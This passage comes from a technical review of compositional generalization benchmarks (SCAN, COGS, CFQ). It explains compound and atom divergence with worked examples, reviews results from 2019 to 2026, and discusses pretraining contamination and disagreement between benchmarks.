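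Geiger and colleagues call fairness a "minimal requirement". Moisio and colleagues reply that Geiger's condition is sufficient but not necessary. They consider it reasonable to expect a network to understand a sentence whose subject has a structure it has never seen in that position, because people can. Their results support this reply. In every row of the noun-phrase table, the baseline learner would still have nothing stored for "the cake on the table" as a subject, yet the transformers got up to 92.4% of such sentences right.

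This shows that a learner can pass a test that is unfair by the 2019 definition, but not that the original COGS data contained enough information for a learner to pass. Those data have only three kinds of noun phrase, one of which appears only in objects, so the rule "phrases with 'on' belong in objects" fits them perfectly. Each added kind of noun phrase that occurs in both subjects and objects makes this rule less plausible. The comparison with people is also less exact than it seems, because children do hear some examples. Kim and Linzen searched a collection of speech to children and found 13 sentences with such a phrase in the subject, compared with more than 100 with one in the object. Nobody has tested whether people would succeed without any examples.

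### Words that a model already knows

All these arguments depend on researchers knowing everything the network was trained on. Researchers know this for networks trained from scratch but not for language models pretrained on large collections of text. The pretraining text contains many sentences in which someone sees a hedgehog or jumps twice, so removing such sentences from the benchmark's training set no longer makes them new to the model.

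Kim, Linzen and Smolensky raised this problem in 2022 and replaced the critical words with words that did not appear in pretraining. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extends their experiment and confirms the result. Pretrained models did far worse with the unfamiliar words, while models without pretraining did about as well as before. The pretrained models' earlier scores had therefore overstated their ability to use words in new ways. But part of the drop may occur because a pretrained model has no useful representation of a completely new word. The frozen transformer of Patel and colleagues shows how much can depend on learning that representation without disturbing the rest of the model.

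Pretraining also has benefits beyond exposure to the test words. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on other languages, or only on program code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Program code usually contains some English in names and comments, so the code result doesn't completely rule out exposure. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse, which suggests that the benefit comes from something languages and code have in common.

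Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, propose to give up the split altogether. They show a model all the examples and ask it to write a program that produces them. In their task, four letters determine a grid of sixteen points. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the points, so there are $2^4 = 16$ examples. The score depends on how compactly the program describes them:

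$$L = \sum_z (n_z + m_z) + 20E, \qquad C = 100 \cdot \frac{320 - L}{280} .$$

Here $n_z$ and $m_z$ are the numbers of letters and grid points in the program's $z$-th rule, and $E$ is the number of examples it gets wrong. Values of $L$ below 40 count as 40, and values above 320 count as 320. A program that handles each letter separately needs eight rules with one letter and four points each, so $L = 40$ and $C = 100$. A program that lists all sixteen examples has $L = 16 \times 20 = 320$ and $C = 0$, even though it makes no mistakes. If the eight-rule program got three examples wrong, it would score 79.

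Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now several generations old. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57.1 for square blocks, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for random sets of points. In the random case, its programs were almost always correct but nearly as long as a full list. The rule is equally compositional in all four cases, so the differences reflect how easily the model could find which points belong together.

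This method avoids leaked combinations, but it measures something different from a held-out test. Since the model sees every example, a full list is a correct solution, and a model may choose it because it is safe. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model would fail on a new combination, and a high score doesn't show that it uses the rule when it answers without writing a program.

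## CFQ: measuring how different the test combinations are

The splits of SCAN and COGS each hold out something a researcher picked by hand, such as a verb, a kind of phrase, or every output above a certain length. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) instead proposed a numerical method that searches for a split in which training and test use the same components about equally often but combine them as differently as possible. To test it, they built Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a large set of English questions.

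Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Both sets use the same verbs, question forms and films equally often, but the test set pairs each verb with the other question form and film.

In CFQ, a program builds every question by applying rules and records which rule depended on which. Keysers and colleagues call the rules atoms and a connected group of rules in this record a compound. Small compounds sit inside larger ones, so counting them all equally would count the same difference several times. A compound therefore gets little weight if it nearly always occurs inside the same larger one. For example, if 60% of a compound's occurrences are inside the same larger compound, its weight is 0.4.

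### Two divergences for six cells

Let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in training and $q_k$ its share in the test. The Chernoff coefficient measures how much the two distributions overlap:

$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha} .$$

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two divergences subtract it from 1, with a different exponent for atoms and compounds:

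$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}), \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(\text{compounds}) .$$

Here is an invented split with two colours and three shapes:

| Cell | Share of training | Share of test |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1/3 | 0 |
| red square | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| red triangle | 0 | 1/3 |
| blue circle | 0 | 1/3 |
| blue square | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| blue triangle | 1/3 | 0 |

Each picture contributes two atoms, a colour and a shape. In both sets, red and blue each make up 1/4 of the atoms and each shape makes up 1/6, so $D_A = 0$. Only the two squares occur in both sets. Each makes up 1/6 of the pictures in both, so each adds 1/6 to the overlap whatever the exponent, and $D_C = 1 - \frac{1}{3} = 0.67$.

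The exponent matters when a compound is rare in training but common in the test. Suppose 1% of the training pictures are red triangles and 1% are blue circles, with correspondingly fewer red circles and blue triangles. The atoms still match exactly. Each of the two added compounds now contributes $0.01^{0.1} \times 0.333^{0.9} = 0.23$ to the overlap, and $D_C$ falls to 0.20. With an exponent of 0.5, it would fall only to 0.55. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often. For atoms, they wanted the frequencies to match, so they used 0.5, which treats the training and test sets alike.

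### The questions and the search

CFQ has 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, generated with 443 rules. One question is "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The network must translate each question into SPARQL, a language for querying databases. Placeholders replace the names, so the network doesn't have to recognise them.

The search for a split starts with an empty training set and an empty test set. At each step, it adds the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor early choice. For a maximum-divergence split, it makes $D_C$ as high as possible while keeping $D_A$ at or below 0.02. The first question is random, so repeated searches find different splits.

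| Split | CFQ, atoms | CFQ, compounds | SCAN, atoms | SCAN, compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| New output patterns | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| Longer outputs | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Maximum divergence | 0.020 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.73–0.74 |

The second row is a variation on the split used by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, in which no query pattern appears in both the training and test sets. On CFQ, it hardly differs from a random split by this measure, presumably because most of the smaller combinations in a new pattern also appear in training.

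Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 CFQ questions per split and on about 8,000 SCAN commands. The maximum-divergence scores are averages over three splits.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal transformer (reuses its layers) | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

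All three networks got the question "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" wrong in every run. The training set had 1,432 questions of this form with two verbs and 909 with two objects, but none with both. Their queries typically left out the condition that the director edited M1. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much, since accuracy had nearly levelled off at about 80,000 training questions.

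### From 19% to 95%

These scores have since been surpassed. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) reached 95.0%, which appears to be the best published result. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, without training it further. They prompted it to break each question into simpler ones and solve those first. For each question, a program also selected 4 to 35 worked examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions to cover the question's parts.

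In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained smaller language models to write the query directly. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B and earlier results that Drozdov and colleagues collected. T5 is a pretrained language model, and LeAR is a network designed to learn grammar rules.

| Model | First split, $D_C = 0.694$ | Second split, $D_C = 0.713$ | Third split, $D_C = 0.704$ | Average |
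|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 65.1% | 32.3% | 25.4% | 40.9% |
| T5-large, intermediate query format | 88.6% | 79.2% | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| LeAR | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Llama, ordinary training | 91.0% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama, plus reinforcement learning | 92.1% | 76.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Codex, with decomposition | 94.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

The 95% score reflects both the model and the procedure, which supplied much of the decomposition that the 2019 networks had to learn. On a sample of 500 questions from the first split, Codex scored 94.4% with the procedure and 80.8% with plain worked examples. Drozdov and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that Codex had not memorised the test answers. That score makes verbatim copying unlikely, but the training data may well have included similar queries, so nobody knows which combinations were new to Codex.

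Reinforcement learning seems to have improved Llama's choice among answers more than its ability to produce them. On the third split, it raised the share of questions Llama answered correctly on a single try from 77.9% to 83.4%, but the share with at least one correct answer in ten tries rose only from 83.3% to 83.6%. Fu and Liu also found that the wrong answers from the model with ordinary training contained more fragments that were common in its training outputs.

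### Equal divergence, unequal difficulty

Keysers and colleagues made splits with target compound divergences from zero to the maximum in steps of 0.1, with at least three splits per target. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test explained only 11% to 22%. They wrote that compound divergence "seems to capture the core difficulty" these networks have with recombination. According to *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up study found the same decline in accuracy in networks designed for recombination, and pretraining T5 did not overcome it.

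That is good evidence that accuracy falls as a split moves from random to maximum divergence, but much weaker evidence about splits at the top of the range. The three splits in the table have almost the same divergence, yet T5-large scored 65% on the first and 25% on the third. The 2019 networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first but averaged only about 9% on the other two. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) reports a similarly wide spread for a program that only parsed the grammar of the questions. Fewer than seven grammatical constructions seemed to cause the difficulty. Two splits with the same divergence can therefore differ in difficulty, because only one may separate the compounds that are hard for a network.

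The format of the answer also affects the score. T5-large doubled its average score when it used an intermediate format for the queries. The questions and splits were the same, so a divergence calculated from the original rules can't explain the gain.

Some hand-chosen SCAN splits are very hard despite having a low compound divergence. Keysers and colleagues point out that the atoms in these splits differ more between training and test. The "jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times their limit, because "jump" is rare in training but occurs in every test command.

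### When accuracy rises with divergence

In September 2026, Moisio and colleagues reported the opposite relationship. In their 120 versions of SCAN, accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.94 for the held-out verb, 0.96 for the held-out verb phrase pattern and 0.89 for the pattern that reorders three phrases. Each figure averages correlations over only four to six levels of type diversity, but the direction is clear. Accuracy also rose with atom divergence.

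The six-cell split shows how this can happen. If we keep the test set and double the training set by adding green and yellow objects in all three shapes, equally often, $D_C$ rises from 0.67 to 0.69 and $D_A$ from 0 to 0.15. Both rise because the test set contains no green or yellow objects. But the test is no harder, and the added objects may help, because they show the same shapes in more colours. Adding verbs to SCAN likewise raises the divergence while making the test on "jump" easier.

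Keysers and colleagues raised the divergence differently, by moving combinations from training to the test, so the network had to handle more new ones. Both findings can therefore be true. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of how well a split tests recombination. This is a fair objection to the broad claim about the core difficulty, but a weaker one to the original method, which limits atom divergence to 0.02. Under that limit, the search would reject the enlarged six-cell split, and almost certainly the SCAN versions with dozens of added verbs.

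### What the frequencies leave out

Moisio and colleagues also object that the measure is based on only the inputs or only the outputs, so it doesn't capture how the inputs determine the outputs. CFQ's record of rules covers both the question and the query, but the formula still compares only how often things occur. The six-cell split has the same divergences whether the model must name the colour and shape or give an arbitrary label for each cell, and arbitrary labels would make the test as unfair as Abramov's.

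A low atom divergence also does not guarantee that the training data determine the answers. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) describes maximum-divergence splits as fair because the individual rules have similar distributions in training and test. But a training set could contain equal numbers of red circles, blue squares and green triangles, and its test set equal numbers of red squares, blue triangles and green circles. $D_A$ would then be 0 and $D_C$ would be 1, the ideal values. Yet a learner that took "red" to mean "round" would get every training picture right. Colour and shape never vary separately in the training data, so the data cannot settle which reading is correct. CFQ is much too varied for such a complete confusion, but the two divergences alone are not enough to rule one out.

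The measure also does not account for composition equivalence. In the chains of functions, for example, moving the identity function to another place would count as a new compound, even though the chain still computes the same function. The same limitation applies to the position-wise and pair-wise divergences of Pruthi and colleagues, which also correlated with accuracy when the length of the chains changed.

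### Benchmarks that rank models differently

Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models similarly. The original results raise doubts about whether CFQ and SCAN measure the same ability. With the same splitting method and similar divergences, the recurrent network came last on CFQ and first on SCAN.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* tests this agreement on a larger scale, though without CFQ. The researchers ran six modelling approaches on 18 splits of four datasets. The approaches were two recurrent networks, a transformer trained from scratch, two pretrained models (T5 and BART), and a network designed for recombination. SCAN and COGS consist of examples generated by rules. GeoQuery and Spider contain questions written by people, which the model must turn into database queries.

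They measured agreement between two splits with Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models ranked alike} - \text{pairs ranked oppositely}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

Six models form 15 pairs. Agreement between splits averaged 0.22, which means two splits ranked about nine of the 15 model pairs in the same order, compared with seven or eight by chance. Agreement between runs of the same split with different seeds averaged 0.76, or about 13 model pairs, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement between splits. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached the researchers' threshold of 0.7 for high agreement. Many of the highest values were between a random split and a compositional one.

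The transformer scored 56% on the new uses in COGS, while one of the recurrent networks scored 21%. On SCAN's length split, the same recurrent network did better, scoring 15% to the transformer's 0%. Newman and colleagues had found that a transformer scored 0% on that split largely because it ended its output in the wrong place, so at least part of this reversal has little to do with recombination.

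Agreement between splits depended more on the source of the data than on the splitting method. It averaged 0.54 between splits of the two datasets written by people, 0.22 between splits of the generated datasets, and 0.19 between a split of one kind and a split of the other. Two splits that used the same method on different data hardly agreed. Some of the disagreement may be a floor effect, since many scores on SCAN are close to zero. When SCAN's test held out a command template, five of the six approaches scored about 1% or less, so their order depends on a handful of commands.
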